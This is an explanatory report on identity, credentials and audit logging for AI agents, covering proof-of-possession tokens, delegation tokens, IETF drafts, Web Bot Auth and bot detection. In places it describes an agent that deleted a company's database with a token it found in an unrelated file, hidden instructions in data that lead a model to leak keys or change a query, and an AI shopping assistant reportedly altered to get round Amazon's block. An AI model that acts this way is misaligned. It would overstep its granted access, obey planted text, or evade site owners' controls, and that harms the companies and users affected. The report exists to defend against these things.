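4. For every call to the resource server, the client sends the token and signs a new proof. This one names the address and type of the request and includes a fingerprint of the token.
5. The resource server checks the signature and confirms that the key matches the fingerprint in the token. It rejects a proof that is too old or names a different request, and it can also reject one that it has seen before.

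Someone who finds the token in a log cannot sign the new proof, so the call fails. DPoP does not stop an attacker who also copies the private key or takes control of the program that holds it. It also does not stop an agent that has been misled into making a harmful request, because the agent's own software will sign that request like any other.

Mutual TLS does much the same thing through the network connection. Both ends of the connection present certificates, and the token works only with the certificate the authorization server bound it to. Google's agents use this method for direct calls to Google's services. When their traffic goes through Google's gateway for agents, they also use DPoP, because a certificate proves identity only for a single connection and the gateway starts a new one.

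If a service accepts only bearer tokens, the company can at least make them expire quickly, which limits how many calls a thief can make with a stolen one. At two calls a second, a thief who steals a token as soon as the server issues it can make 2 × 60 × 60 = 7,200 calls if the token is valid for 60 minutes, but only 2 × 60 × 5 = 600 if it is valid for 5 minutes. A later theft leaves time for fewer calls.

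A short token lifetime gives less protection against an action that takes only one call. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database needed a single request, which would have worked with a five-minute token too. A short lifetime also doesn't help if the thief obtains the longer-lived credential that the client uses to get new tokens. And the agent must renew a five-minute token twelve times an hour, so a brief failure of the login service can interrupt its work. That risk seems acceptable for an agent with access to payroll or live customer data.

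### Keeping secrets away from the model

An agent's software needs credentials, but the model that chooses its actions does not need to see them. Anything in the model's context, the text it works from, may end up in its answers or in the requests it sends to tools. For example, a hidden instruction in a usage record could cause the model to include the agent's API key in a web request. In Baron's survey, which measured opinion rather than incidents, 81% of respondents agreed that manipulated prompts could cause an agent to reveal credentials.

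Keeping a secret out of the prompt is not enough if the agent can open the file that contains it. NIST warns that agents may exploit forgotten credentials, as the PocketOS agent did with a token from an unrelated file. A company should therefore assume that an agent may use any secret it can access.

It is safer to have an intermediary program handle credentials than to give them to the model. For example, when a billing agent needs April's usage records, the model sends a request without a credential. The intermediary checks that the agent is allowed to read the records, takes the credential from a vault, attaches it and forwards the request. The model receives only the records. The intermediary should run where the agent cannot read its memory or files, and it should remove credentials from any error messages it returns.

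Amazon and Google both sell services that manage credentials for agents, but they differ in whether the agent can read those credentials. AWS says that only the combination of agent and user that originally obtained a credential can retrieve it from Amazon's vault. AWS's *Features of AgentCore Identity* adds that the agent must first prove its workload identity. Amazon's toolkit then passes the credential to the agent's code. Developers no longer need to write secrets into their files, but an agent that can run commands inside the same program might still read one. Google can keep users' credentials encrypted until they reach its gateway, so the agent never holds them in readable form. This protection applies only when a customer uses Google's agent identities together with the gateway and Gemini Enterprise, its AI product for companies.

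An intermediary protects the secret but not everything it gives access to. A misled billing agent can still ask the intermediary to make any request the agent's permissions allow. The vault also becomes an attractive target because it holds many agents' credentials.

### What the current products do

Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Okta offer identities for agents. The descriptions below of how these products are meant to work come from the companies' own documentation, not from tests.

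| Product | What gets an identity | How the agent proves it |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Entra Agent ID | Each agent that a developer creates from a template | With credentials that belong to the template |
| Amazon AgentCore Identity | Each agent in a central directory, including agents that run outside Amazon's hosting service | With a workload identity |
| Google Cloud Agent Identity | Each agent on a supported Google service | With a certificate based on SPIFFE |
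| Okta | Each agent that an administrator registers or imports | With a client secret, a key pair or a SPIFFE token |

Microsoft's templates, called blueprints, make large numbers of agents easier to manage. According to Microsoft, disabling a blueprint stops all its agents from authenticating, and OAuth permissions granted to the blueprint pass to all of them. The agents have separate identities but depend on the blueprint's credentials, so anyone who steals those credentials can act as any of the agents. Microsoft therefore advises using separate blueprints for agents that should not be compromised in the same break-in. If the billing and payroll agents shared a blueprint, they would appear under different names in the log, but one stolen credential could expose both sets of data.

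Microsoft also presents separate log entries as an advantage of agent identities. But it lists as a known limitation that audit logs do not distinguish agents by default. The logs record an agent identity's actions under the same type as an ordinary application's. Some agents need a user account to have a mailbox, and the logs record that account's actions as a user's. An investigator has to look up the identifier to find out which entries came from an agent.

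Okta and Microsoft disagree about client secrets, which are passwords for software. Okta's *Add AI agents manually* recommends them for agents that run on servers. Microsoft recommends them only for development and testing, and prefers certificates, or credentials that its platform manages without a stored secret. Microsoft's advice is better. A client secret is easy to set up, but anyone who copies it can pose as the agent until someone changes it.

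*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, warns that if each vendor builds its own system, developers could have to build the same connections repeatedly and companies could end up with several security models. Shared standards remove some of this work. For example, Okta can recognise an agent by a SPIFFE token from another system, and Microsoft publishes instructions for connecting agents on Amazon's and Google's clouds. But an agent that uses several of these products may still have a different identifier in each, and the company's register has to link those identifiers.

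### Rotating credentials and retiring the identity

Rotation means replacing a credential without waiting for evidence of a leak. The administrator issues a new credential, confirms that the agent is using it and then cancels the old one. Administrators sometimes forget this last step, which leaves both credentials working.

How often to rotate a credential depends on its type. SPIRE commonly replaces its documents within an hour, and Google's certificates for agents last 24 hours and renew automatically. Microsoft recommends replacing the certificates on its blueprints at least once a year. A year may be tolerable for a private key inside hardware that does not release it, but far too long for an API key in a settings file. Automatic replacement is safer where a platform offers it, since nobody has to remember the date.

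In Baron's survey, 20% of respondents said their organisations rotate agents' credentials continuously or for each use, 17% said daily or weekly, 21% said monthly or less often, and 9% said rarely or never. The other 33% did not know. Baron interprets that last figure as a gap in control, which may be right, though some of those respondents may work in teams that don't handle credentials. The survey asked for one answer per organisation, so it can't show whether the most powerful credentials are rotated more often than the rest.

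An agent's identity should be removed when it is no longer needed. Microsoft suggests that sponsors confirm every 6 to 12 months that each agent is still necessary, and that administrators check every quarter for agents with no recent activity. Microsoft also supports granting access with an end date. The sponsor gets a warning beforehand, and the access expires if the sponsor does nothing. This is a good default because people rarely get round to removing access that causes them no trouble.

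For a planned retirement, the administrator should disable the agent's identity before deleting it, in case another process depends on the agent. The administrator should then cancel the agent's tokens and keys, remove its permissions from each system and delete its accounts. The register entry should remain, marked as closed, so that someone reading an old log can tell which agent the identifier referred to. A misbehaving agent should be shut down faster.

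SCIM, the System for Cross-domain Identity Management, can automate part of this. It gives directories and applications a standard way to exchange instructions about accounts. When the company registers the billing agent, its directory can send the reporting application a request to create an account. If the agent's details change, the directory sends an update, and when the company retires the agent, the directory sends a request to disable or delete the account. Administrators don't have to remember where the agent had access and visit each application.

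Booth and colleagues point out that SCIM provides neither authentication nor authorization. It can create the billing agent's account, but it doesn't check who is using the account or decide whether a request is allowed. It works only with applications that support it. Its core standard describes users and groups, so a company may have to record an agent as a kind of user or add its own fields. Deleting an account may not cancel tokens that the application has already accepted, which is another reason to keep token lifetimes short.

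Some cleanup remains manual even within one vendor's products. After an agent is deleted in Google Cloud, its permissions stay listed in the access policies until an administrator removes them, although a replacement agent can't use them. In Microsoft's directory, a deleted agent's user account remains. It can no longer sign in, but it isn't shown as disabled or deleted. Neither product can be expected to find an API key that a developer created outside it and left in a project folder. If that key isn't listed in the register, it may keep working long after the agent is deleted.

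## Recording which agent acted and for whom

Once the billing agent has its own identity, it can log in as itself. The usage-records service also has to identify who the agent is working for, because the analyst's permissions should limit what the agent can show the analyst, and an investigator may later ask who started the work.

A token can represent an agent acting for an analyst in two ways. With impersonation, the agent acts under the analyst's identity, so the service can identify only the analyst. With delegation, the agent acts under its own identity, and the service can identify both. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, describes how software can obtain either kind of token. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, published it in January 2020 as RFC 8693.

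### How an agent obtains a delegation token

1. The analyst logs in, and the agent's software receives a token that identifies the analyst.
2. The agent proves its own identity and receives a second token.
3. The agent's software sends both tokens to the authorization server, with the name of the service it wants to use and the scopes it wants there.
4. The authorization server checks both tokens and decides whether this agent may act for this analyst. The analyst's token can include a field called "may_act", which names the permitted agent.
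5. If the server agrees, it issues a new token that names both of them. The agent presents this token to the service.

The new token usually takes the form of a JSON Web Token (JWT), a short list of fields that the authorization server signs. An invented one for the March repair might contain this:

```
{
  "iss": "company-login",
  "jti": "5c21",
  "sub": "analyst-417",
  "act": { "sub": "billing-agent" },
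  "aud": "usage-records",
  "scope": "usage.read",
  "exp": 1775125800
}
```

- "iss" is the issuer, here the company's login service.
- "jti" is a unique number for this token, which lets an investigator find it again.
- "sub", the subject, is the person for whom the agent is acting.
- "act", the actor, is the agent that is doing the work.
- "aud", the audience, is the service that should accept the token. Other services should refuse it.
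- "scope" lists what the agent may do there.
- "exp" is the expiry time, in seconds since the start of 1970. This token expires at 10:30 UTC on 2 April 2026.

An agent impersonating the analyst would present this instead:

```
{
  "iss": "company-login",
  "jti": "5c22",
  "sub": "analyst-417",
  "aud": "usage-records",
  "scope": "usage.read",
  "exp": 1775125800
}
```

The second token differs only in its number and in lacking the "act" field. It can be just as narrow and expire just as soon, so impersonation does not always mean broad access. But the service's log will name only the analyst. The authorization server may have recorded that an agent asked for the token. An investigator would then have to match the two logs, which could be difficult if the analyst was using the same service that morning.

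A developer can implement impersonation by accident. If the agent's software sends only the analyst's token in step 3, the server has no second identity to include. Even if the software also sends the agent's token, RFC 8693 lets the authorization server decide whether to name both the analyst and the agent in the token it issues. A service that does not recognise the "act" field may ignore it and log only the analyst. A company should therefore check the tokens its server issues and the log entries its services write, rather than rely on a product's claim to support RFC 8693.

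A single token request should also be limited, because a client that asks for several scopes at several services is asking for every combination of them. If the billing agent asks for "read" and "edit" at both the usage-records service and the query service, it is asking for four permissions, including permission to edit the usage records. Using a separate token for each service avoids this.

### An agent with no user behind it

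Suppose the billing agent also checks the totals by itself on the first of each month. Nobody requested that particular run, so the agent is neither impersonating anyone nor acting under delegation. The token should name the agent as the subject and have no "act" field. The register entry already shows who is responsible for the agent, so developers should not add the name of whoever set up the schedule. If they did, the log would show that person reading usage records when they may have been on holiday.

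As South points out, one agent can alternate between working alone and working for a user. If the monthly check finds an error and the analyst then asks for a repair, the agent needs a new token for the repair, with the analyst as the token's subject.

Agents that serve a whole team are harder to handle. Three analysts who share the billing agent in a chat channel may have different permissions, but the token has room for only one subject. South found no widely used protocol for this case. The simplest workaround is to obtain a separate token for each request, in the name of the person who made it. This fails when one analyst's request depends on data that the agent fetched for another.

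### A user who is offline

The agent may find at two in the morning that it needs a permission the analyst did not grant. For this case South recommends Client Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA), which separates the request for approval from the answer:

1. The agent's software asks the authorization server for the permission and adds a short message about what it wants to do.
2. The server sends the request to the analyst's phone or another trusted device.
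3. The agent continues with work that does not depend on the answer.
4. The analyst approves or refuses when convenient.
5. The agent learns the result in one of three ways. It can ask the server at intervals ("poll"), wait for a notice that the answer is ready ("ping") or receive the full result directly ("push").

The server records who approved the request and when. CIBA suits occasional serious decisions, but Otsuka and colleagues object that it cannot keep up with the number of requests autonomous agents make. The message on the phone also comes from the agent's side, so if hidden text has misled the model, the message may be misleading too, unless the software builds it from the actual operation.

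A draft submitted to the IETF in June 2026 would let a service require a person's approval for sensitive operations. When an agent requests such an operation, the service responds with a challenge. The agent takes the challenge to the authorization server, which obtains a person's approval and issues an access token describing the approved operation. This gives better evidence than a general permission because the approval covers one operation and the service controls when approval is required.

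### A user who has left the company

Suppose the agent obtains a token at 11:55 and the analyst leaves the company at noon. The token may remain valid after the analyst's account is closed because, as Jones and colleagues explain, an exchange happens once and creates no firm link between the old tokens and the new one. If the token lasts 15 minutes, the agent can keep acting for the former employee until 12:10.

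A refresh token, a longer-lived credential that software uses to obtain new access tokens, is more dangerous. The standard allows an authorization server to issue one for work that continues without the user, so an agent might act for months in the name of someone who has left the organization.

South describes the Shared Signals Framework, which lets a login service notify other systems almost immediately when it closes an account or withdraws access. It helps only if those systems are set up to receive the notifications. South also suggests credentials that allow a fixed number of operations, which limits the harm if they are cancelled late.

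When someone leaves, the company should cancel every delegation that person made and ask their successor to approve a replacement for each. Changing the name on an existing delegation, though quicker, would record an approval the successor never gave. The company should never reuse the departed person's identifier, just as it never reuses an agent's.

### An agent that crosses into another company's system

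The finance department may keep its budgets in an application that another company runs. In the usual OAuth sequence, the analyst would approve the connection on that application's screen, and the analyst's employer might never learn of it. *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant* (Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell, 2026) instead routes the connection through the employer's login service, which the budget application already trusts to log people in.

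1. The analyst logs in through the employer's login service, and the application that runs the agent receives proof of this.
2. The application sends the proof back to the login service and asks for a grant addressed to the budget company.
3. The login service checks the employer's rules and issues a signed grant that identifies the analyst, the application and the intended recipient.
4. The application presents the grant to the budget company's authorization server, which applies its own rules and may allow less than the application requested.
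5. That server issues an access token, and the agent can read the budgets.

The employer can now see and block such connections, and the analyst has no extra screen to click through. The grant is short-lived (1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes, in the draft's example) and valid for only one recipient, so an agent that continues to a third company needs a new one.

The draft specifies much less about the agent. It permits an "act" field in the grant but does not define how the login service should check the agent's token or whether the service should include the agent in the grant. The budget company may therefore learn which analyst and which application made the request, but not which agent. Parecki and colleagues warn that the application's identity is no substitute for the agent's. They leave the missing rules to later documents because a careless rule could let an application pair the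 analyst's genuine token with an unrelated agent's token and overstate what that agent may do.

### When one agent passes work to another

Suppose the billing agent finds the fault and asks a second agent, which specialises in database queries, to correct it. The billing agent passes on its token. The query agent then takes this token and proof of its own identity to the authorization server and exchanges them for a new token:

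```
{
  "iss": "company-login",
  "jti": "5c23",
  "sub": "analyst-417",
  "act": {
    "sub": "query-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "billing-agent" }
  },
  "aud": "query-service",
  "scope": "query.edit",
  "exp": 1775125800
}
```

The analyst is still the subject. The outer "act" field names the agent making the request now, and the inner one names the agent before it. Each further agent adds a layer to the record, while the permissions should only shrink. The number of layers can exceed the number of agents, because an agent that exchanges its token twice may appear twice.

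Jones and colleagues require the query service to base its decision solely on the main fields and the current agent. The record lists earlier agents for information only, so the service could not use the list to refuse work that had passed through an agent it distrusted.

The service also has no good way to check the earlier names. It can verify the authorization server's signature, but that proves only that the server put those names in the token. The billing agent has signed nothing that the service can see. Inside one company this may not matter much, since the same authorization server handled each exchange and can compare the token with its own log. If the work has passed through three companies, the last server may have copied the earlier names from a token that someone else issued. A faulty or compromised server along the way could leave out an agent or invent one. Prasad, Krishnan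 and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, trace the problem to the standard, which allows nested names but has no common rules for preserving and validating them across exchanges.

### Transaction Tokens and the other drafts

A single request often passes through several programs inside a company. In *Transaction Tokens*, Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman (2026) propose giving each program the same signed description of the request, called a Transaction Token. When the request arrives, a central service exchanges the caller's access token for a Transaction Token, which each program passes on unchanged.

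The token contains a transaction number ("txn"), the user or program behind the request ("sub"), and the program that asked for the token ("req_wl"). Two more fields hold the transaction's details ("tctx") and its circumstances, such as the caller's network address ("rctx"). In the draft's example, a customer buys 100 Microsoft shares and the token lasts six minutes. A compromised program in the middle could not change the order to 1,000 shares without invalidating the signature.

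The token protects the start of the record better than the middle, because it does not change and so does not list the programs it has passed through. Each program has to log the transaction number instead. The token is valid only within a group of systems under common control, such as one company's. Someone who copies it can also reuse it until it expires, unless the receiving programs keep track of which transaction numbers have been used.

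Tulshibagwale and colleagues also let a program start a transaction for a user it has chosen, without a token from that user, for example in a scheduled job. They describe this as impersonation. A company that allows it should restrict it to a few programs, because otherwise the analyst's name could appear on work the analyst never requested.

Agents fit the design awkwardly because they choose many of their steps after work begins. A token issued at the start could describe the task only as "repair the billing query". One issued later could describe the exact edit, but the agent would have to supply that description. *Transaction Tokens For Agents* (Raut, 2026) would at least add separate fields for the agent and for whoever started it, and the second could be omitted when an agent works alone.

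Several other drafts deal with chains of agents. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain Delegation for OAuth 2.0 Access Tokens*, propose a list of delegations that a service could verify cryptographically. Prasad and colleagues offer six versions of the record, which differ in whether the chain is merely declared or cryptographically verified, and in whether it discloses all the agents, some of them or only the current one. Disclosing all the agents helps an investigator but may reveal to an outside company how its customer organises its work.

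The draft *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) would have different kinds of token describe agents in the same way. A second draft by McGuinness, *Identity Continuation Assertion for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (2026), would carry evidence of a chain forward without making the user log in again. *OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining Across Domains* (Schwenkschuster, Kasselman and colleagues, 2026) provides the general method for carrying identity between organisations. The grant for the budget application builds on this method.

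Anyone can submit a draft to the IETF, and it expires after six months unless its authors post a new version. Drafts that a working group has adopted have more support than drafts from individuals.

| Draft by | What it would add | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Schwenkschuster and colleagues | Identity carried between organisations | Approved and awaiting publication in August 2026 |
| Tulshibagwale and colleagues | A signed description of one transaction | Agreed by the working group in August 2026, with submission for approval planned for December |
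| Parecki and colleagues | Access to another company's application through a shared login service | Working group draft of May 2026, expiry date 22 November |
| Raut | Agent and user fields in Transaction Tokens | Individual draft, expiry date 6 October 2026 |
| Liu and colleagues | A verifiable list of delegations | Individual draft, expiry date 18 September 2026 |
| McGuinness | A common description of agents | Individual draft, expiry date 1 November 2026 |
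| McGuinness | Evidence of a chain without a new login | Individual draft, expiry date 9 December 2026 |
| Prasad and colleagues | Six versions of the chain record | Individual draft, expiry date 17 December 2026 |

The drafts overlap and probably won't all become standards. For now, a company can use RFC 8693 inside its own systems, where it controls the authorization server and can check the server's log. Building a product around any one of the verifiable chains would be risky.

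### An academic proposal and what developers have built since

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, a 2025 paper by Tobin South and colleagues, set out a fuller design before most of these drafts appeared. The design uses three tokens. One identifies the user, another identifies the agent and describes its properties, and a delegation token connects the two and states what the user has allowed. The paper also proposes translating a user's plain-language instructions into access rules that a computer can enforce. The design's main advantage is that it extends OAuth and the login systems companies already have.

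Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, accept that delegation tokens let companies reuse existing systems, but object that a token's contents are fixed once it is issued. An analyst might want to let an agent read a mailbox only while the agent is working inside the company network, and whether it is inside can change from one minute to the next. Ibrahim and Li therefore store delegations in a central graph of users, agents and resources, and check it at each action. They built this on OpenFGA, an open-source authorization system, and measured its speed on large artificial sets of permissions. The design makes access easier to withdraw, but every service has to be able to reach the graph, which is a demanding requirement for services run by another company.

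Developers have also begun to implement the IETF's drafts. An IETF summary of the work by Schwenkschuster and colleagues reports many implementations and names version 26.5 of Keycloak, an open-source login server. In June 2026 a developer told the IETF about authgent, a public demonstration that combines that method with Transaction Tokens. These projects show that programmers can build the parts, but a demonstration does not show how well the records survive in a large company with dozens of older applications.

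### What a log line must hold

Suppose someone finds that the billing query changed at 10:22 and now omits a department. The investigator needs to know who made the change, for whom, under which grant and on what input.

| Question | What to record | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Who acted? | The agent, its run number and its configuration version | query-agent, run 8841, version 12 |
| For whom? | The user, or the schedule that started the work, and any earlier agents | analyst-417, through billing-agent |
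| Under which grant? | The token's number, issuer, scope and expiry | 5c23 from company-login, query.edit, until 10:30 |
| On what input? | References to the request and to everything the model read | Request 302, usage file 77 |
| What happened? | The operation, the resource, the result and the time | Edited monthly-billing, succeeded, 10:22:07 |

No single system has all this information. The query service can record the token and the edit, but not what the model read. The agent's own software has to record that, and both systems should log a shared number, such as a token or transaction number, so that an investigator can match the entries. Both should also log refused requests, since a series of refusals may be the first sign that something has misled an agent.

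Companies are most likely to leave out the input, because no standard token field covers it. The log can point to a stored copy instead of containing the full text, and include a fingerprint, a short value computed from the text that would no longer match if anyone altered the copy. The copies need their own access limits and a deletion date, since prompts and usage records can contain salaries or customers' names. The agent should not be able to edit the copies or the log.

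Logs should not contain working tokens. Tulshibagwale and colleagues forbid logging a complete Transaction Token, because anyone who could read the log might reuse the token. They suggest recording a fingerprint of the token, or its contents without the signature.

### Whether the user intended the act

In this case, the records show that the query agent made the edit for the analyst under a valid grant. The signature proves that the authorization server issued a token for that agent and that analyst, but not that the analyst wanted the department removed. If it was a bearer token, a thief could have used it, so even the agent's name in the records might be wrong.

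The analyst may have asked the agent to leave the department out. Or the analyst may have written "fix the totals", and the agent decided that the department's figures were duplicates. Or a usage record may have contained a hidden instruction to leave the department out. The token would be identical in all three cases, since "query.edit" covers any edit to the query. Only the stored input could help an investigator tell the cases apart.

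South traces the difficulty to the way people give agents instructions. Clicking a button marked "delete" is fairly clear evidence of what someone wants, but an agent may have to work from a forwarded email thread or a voice message, so what it does also depends on how it interprets the user's words.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol is designed to record the user's intention more directly. The user signs an "Intent Mandate" containing the general instruction, and later a "Cart Mandate" approving a specific purchase. For tasks approved in advance, however, the agent can produce the Cart Mandate itself if the purchase meets the conditions in the Intent Mandate. The record then proves that the purchase met those conditions, but the user may never have seen the purchase.

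Otsuka and colleagues list verifying intent among the gaps that more engineering alone will not close. They are probably right about open-ended tasks, because no token can record a decision that the analyst never made. But for a few serious operations, a company can show the analyst the exact change to the query before the agent makes it, and store the text the analyst saw with the analyst's answer.

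## Recognising an agent that looks like a person

Tokens that name both the agent and its user help only if the agent presents one. Suppose the analyst logs in to a supplier's website using a browser with a built-in AI assistant, then asks the assistant to download last quarter's invoices. At login, the website gives the browser a cookie, a string of characters that the browser sends back with each later request to identify the account. The assistant works through the same browser, so its requests carry the same cookie. The Educated Guesswork blog post *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity* describes an agent that shares all the browser's secrets in this way as "basically the user".

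To the company's own systems, an agent running under the analyst's account on a laptop looks much like the analyst, and an agent with the analyst's password can log in from any computer. NIST considers the problem harder for consumer services than for employers, because a consumer service has little or no control over how its customers' agents identify themselves.

### Three questions about one session

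The supplier may want to know three different things about the session:

- Is this a declared agent? The software can identify itself, and a signature can support the claim.
- Is this an undeclared agent? The website can only estimate this from how the session looks.
- Is a person present now? The website can ask for something that requires a person at that moment.

Answering one of these questions doesn't answer the others. The analyst may watch while a declared agent works, or may log in personally and then leave an undeclared agent working alone. The checks available to the website also establish different things.

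| Check | What a pass shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Signed request | Someone with a particular operator's key signed it | Which user the agent is working for |
| CAPTCHA | Something solved a puzzle | Whether a person solved it |
| Behavioural signals | The session resembles earlier sessions by people | Whether a person is in control |
| Passkey with a gesture | Someone approved a login on the user's device | Who or what acts afterwards |
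| Personhood credential | An issuer once checked that the holder was a real person | Whether that person is there now |

None of these checks shows whether the analyst authorized the download. Khoury and Cerda (2026), in *Pindrop Comment on NIST NCCoE Concept Paper*, argue that this matters more than whether the visitor is a machine. They have a point, since a test for machines would miss a human thief using the analyst's password but flag the analyst's own AI assistant. They propose that systems continuously monitor behaviour and context to decide what to allow. Their employer, Pindrop, works on fraud detection, so it has an interest in that approach.

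### How Web Bot Auth identifies a declared agent

Websites have long recognised automated visitors by their network address or by the User-Agent string, a short text in which a browser or other program names itself. Anyone can copy the string, and cloud companies rent out the same addresses to many customers. Web Bot Auth adds a cryptographic signature. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, set out how it works:

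1. The agent's operator creates a private key for signing and publishes the matching public key at a web address.
2. When the agent requests a page, its software signs the name of the website and the address of the public key, together with a start time and an expiry time.
3. The software adds three lines, called headers, to the request. "Signature" contains the signature, "Signature-Input" lists what it covers and which key made it, and "Signature-Agent" gives the address of the public key.
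4. The website fetches the public key from that address, unless it already has a recent copy.
5. The website checks the signature and the expiry time. If both are good, it can use the address as the agent's identity, and allow, limit or block it.

A website that receives an unsigned request can refuse it and ask for a signature. It can also leave the checking to a service that sits in front of many websites.

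A valid signature proves that someone holding a key published at that address signed the message, but not who runs the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether anyone authorised the request. By default the public key sits in a reserved place on an internet domain, so the domain's operator vouches for it. If the domain belongs to a well-known company, the supplier can reasonably attribute the agent to that company, provided nobody has stolen the key. An unfamiliar domain gives the supplier only a name to recognise next time. An operator with a bad reputation can switch to a new address. Meunier and Major don't try to prevent this; they designed the system for honest operators who want websites to recognise them.

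The website must store each key together with its address. If it looked up keys alone, an agent could sign with its own key while naming another company's address, and the website would attribute the request to that company.

The minimum signature covers the name of the website but not the page or the content of the request, so someone who copied it could attach it to other requests to the same website until it expired. Meunier and Major recommend an expiry of no more than 24 hours, and suggest that agents also sign the type of request and the page. The operator cannot cancel a stolen key immediately. It can remove the public key, but websites may keep accepting signatures until they refresh their copies, which could take a day in an example from the August version.

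The signature for the analyst's browser would probably come from the browser's maker. The supplier would learn which product was acting but not that the analyst had asked it to, because the draft doesn't cover delegation. The August version also forbids tying a signing key to a specific person, to prevent websites from using it to track people. Signing is easier for agents that run on their operator's own servers, because a browser maker that put the same private key in every copy on its customers' laptops could not expect the key to stay secret.

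Most requests have no signature. In the August version, Meunier and Major warn that a website can't tell from a missing signature whether the sender is a person, a program or someone trying to hide. The supplier therefore can't treat unsigned sessions as human. The draft is at an early stage. The IETF made it a working group document on 1 September 2026, and this version expires on 5 March 2027.

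### CAPTCHAs and behavioural signals

A website needs less direct evidence to find agents that do not declare themselves. One source is the CAPTCHA, a puzzle that is supposed to be easy for people and difficult for software, such as picking out the photographs that contain a bus. A correct answer used to be fairly good evidence of a person, but AI models can now solve many of these puzzles because they can read distorted text and recognise objects in photographs. An agent can also ask its user to solve the puzzle and then continue alone. A wrong answer is not good evidence of an agent either, because people with poor eyesight may fail a picture puzzle.

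Any error rate for a CAPTCHA quickly goes out of date, because it applies to one kind of puzzle and the models tested on it. A puzzle that most agents failed in early 2025 may be easy for a current model.

Behavioural detection works in the background. The website records the timing of clicks, the path of the mouse, the order in which a visitor opens pages and similar details, and a program estimates whether the behaviour looks more like a person's or like software's. Many detectors also use details of the device and network, but these help less with an assistant in the analyst's own browser, since the device, the network address and the cookie all belong to the analyst. Some people also look automated because of the tools they use. A screen reader, which reads pages aloud to people who cannot see them, moves through a page differently from a mouse, and a password manager fills in a form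 faster than anyone can type.

Developers can also change their software to avoid detection. Amazon accuses Perplexity, an AI company, of doing this with Comet, a browser whose assistant can shop for its user. In *Demand to Cease and Desist*, Amazon's lawyer, Kaba (2025), wrote that Amazon first identified the assistant's activity in August 2025 and introduced a measure to restrict it, and that within 24 hours Perplexity released a version that got round the measure. This is one side's account in a legal dispute, but if it is right, Amazon could detect the assistant but couldn't keep it out for long.

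A single accuracy figure from a vendor is not enough to judge a detector. The supplier would need to know what share of agents the detector catches, what share of people it wrongly flags, and which agents and people were tested. Results from agents running on remote servers, for example, may not apply to assistants in customers' own browsers.

### Why half the flags can be wrong

A detector with low error rates can still produce many false alarms if most visitors are people. Suppose agents run 2,000 of a website's 100,000 sessions and people run the rest. A detector that catches 95% of the agents and wrongly flags 2% of the people would flag 1,900 agent sessions and 1,960 human sessions.

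- Agents flagged: 2,000 × 0.95 = 1,900
- People flagged: 98,000 × 0.02 = 1,960
- All flags: 1,900 + 1,960 = 3,860
- Share of flags that are right: 1,900 ÷ 3,860, or about 49%

A flagged visitor is thus slightly more likely to be a person than an agent. The detector also misses 100 agents, which remain among the 96,140 sessions without a flag. These numbers are invented, and the result changes a great deal with the assumptions:

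| Change to the example | Agents flagged | People flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,900 | 1,960 | 49% |
| Agents run 20,000 of the sessions | 19,000 | 1,600 | 92% |
| The detector wrongly flags 0.2% of people | 1,900 | 196 | 91% |
| 1,500 of the 2,000 agents declare themselves | 475 | 1,960 | 20% |

In the last row, 1,500 agents sign their requests, so the website no longer needs the detector to find them. Only 500 undeclared agents remain for the detector to catch, but it still flags as many people as before. So if Web Bot Auth became common, a flag from the same detector would be weaker evidence that a visitor is an agent than it is now.

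With numbers like these, the supplier should not lock an account because of one flag. It could ask the visitor to log in again before a payment, which takes a real customer a few seconds. An investigator should also treat the flag as a clue. The log can make clear that the flag is an estimate by recording "probable agent" along with the detector's version and score.

### What shows that a person is present

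A passkey is better evidence than a puzzle that a user is a person. It replaces a password with two cryptographic keys. The user's device or password manager holds the private key, and the website stores the public key.

1. The website sends the device a random number.
2. The device asks the user for a gesture, such as touching a sensor, scanning a fingerprint or entering a PIN.
3. The device signs the number with the private key and reports whether it only detected a touch or also checked a fingerprint, face or PIN.
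4. The website checks the signature with the public key.

The random number prevents anyone from reusing an old answer. A touch shows that someone was at the device, and a fingerprint or PIN shows that the person could unlock it. The website still has to trust the device to report the gesture accurately, which is harder if the kind of device or software holding the passkey is unknown.

The gesture also shows only that a person was present at that moment. The analyst can log in with a fingerprint, give the assistant its instructions and leave. The session may stay open for hours, and the log will show that a person approved the login. The supplier should require a new gesture for each serious action, such as changing the bank account that receives refunds. It should show the new account number on the analyst's phone, where the assistant in the browser can't alter it.

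Phone calls and video meetings are a less reliable way to confirm approval than they used to be. Khoury and Cerda point out that synthetic voices and faces can convincingly imitate the person who is supposed to approve an action. They recommend recording how the system checked that person's identity, and linking the record to the permission the agent received and to what it did afterwards. An investigator could then judge whether an approval existed and how strong it was.

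A personhood credential is meant to show that its holder is a real person without revealing which one. An issuer, such as a government office, checks each applicant once and tries to issue only one credential per person. The holder can then prove to a website that they have a credential without giving their name. In some designs, each website sees a different pseudonym, so websites cannot combine their records about the holder. Limiting each person to one credential could stop someone from opening a thousand accounts. The supplier still would not know who or what is using the browser, because the holder can let an agent use the credential or sell it to someone else. Some people may also lack the documents or the phone that an issuer requires.

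The FIDO (Fast Identity Online) Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, is looking at ways to issue authenticators to agents and bind them to users' identities, according to NIST's August post. The analyst could then keep the passkey and give the assistant its own login, so the supplier could see both that an agent was acting and whose agent it was. Web Bot Auth does not provide that link to a user. But NIST describes FIDO's work as "still in early phases", so the supplier can't rely on it yet.

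### Amazon's case against Perplexity

These methods do not settle whether a website may require agents to identify themselves. Amazon and Perplexity have been fighting over this in court since November 2025. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that it did not authorize the company's AI products to use its store. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) reports that Perplexity declined to use a User-Agent string that would have let Amazon identify and block the assistant. Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a 1986 federal anti-hacking law, and a similar California law.

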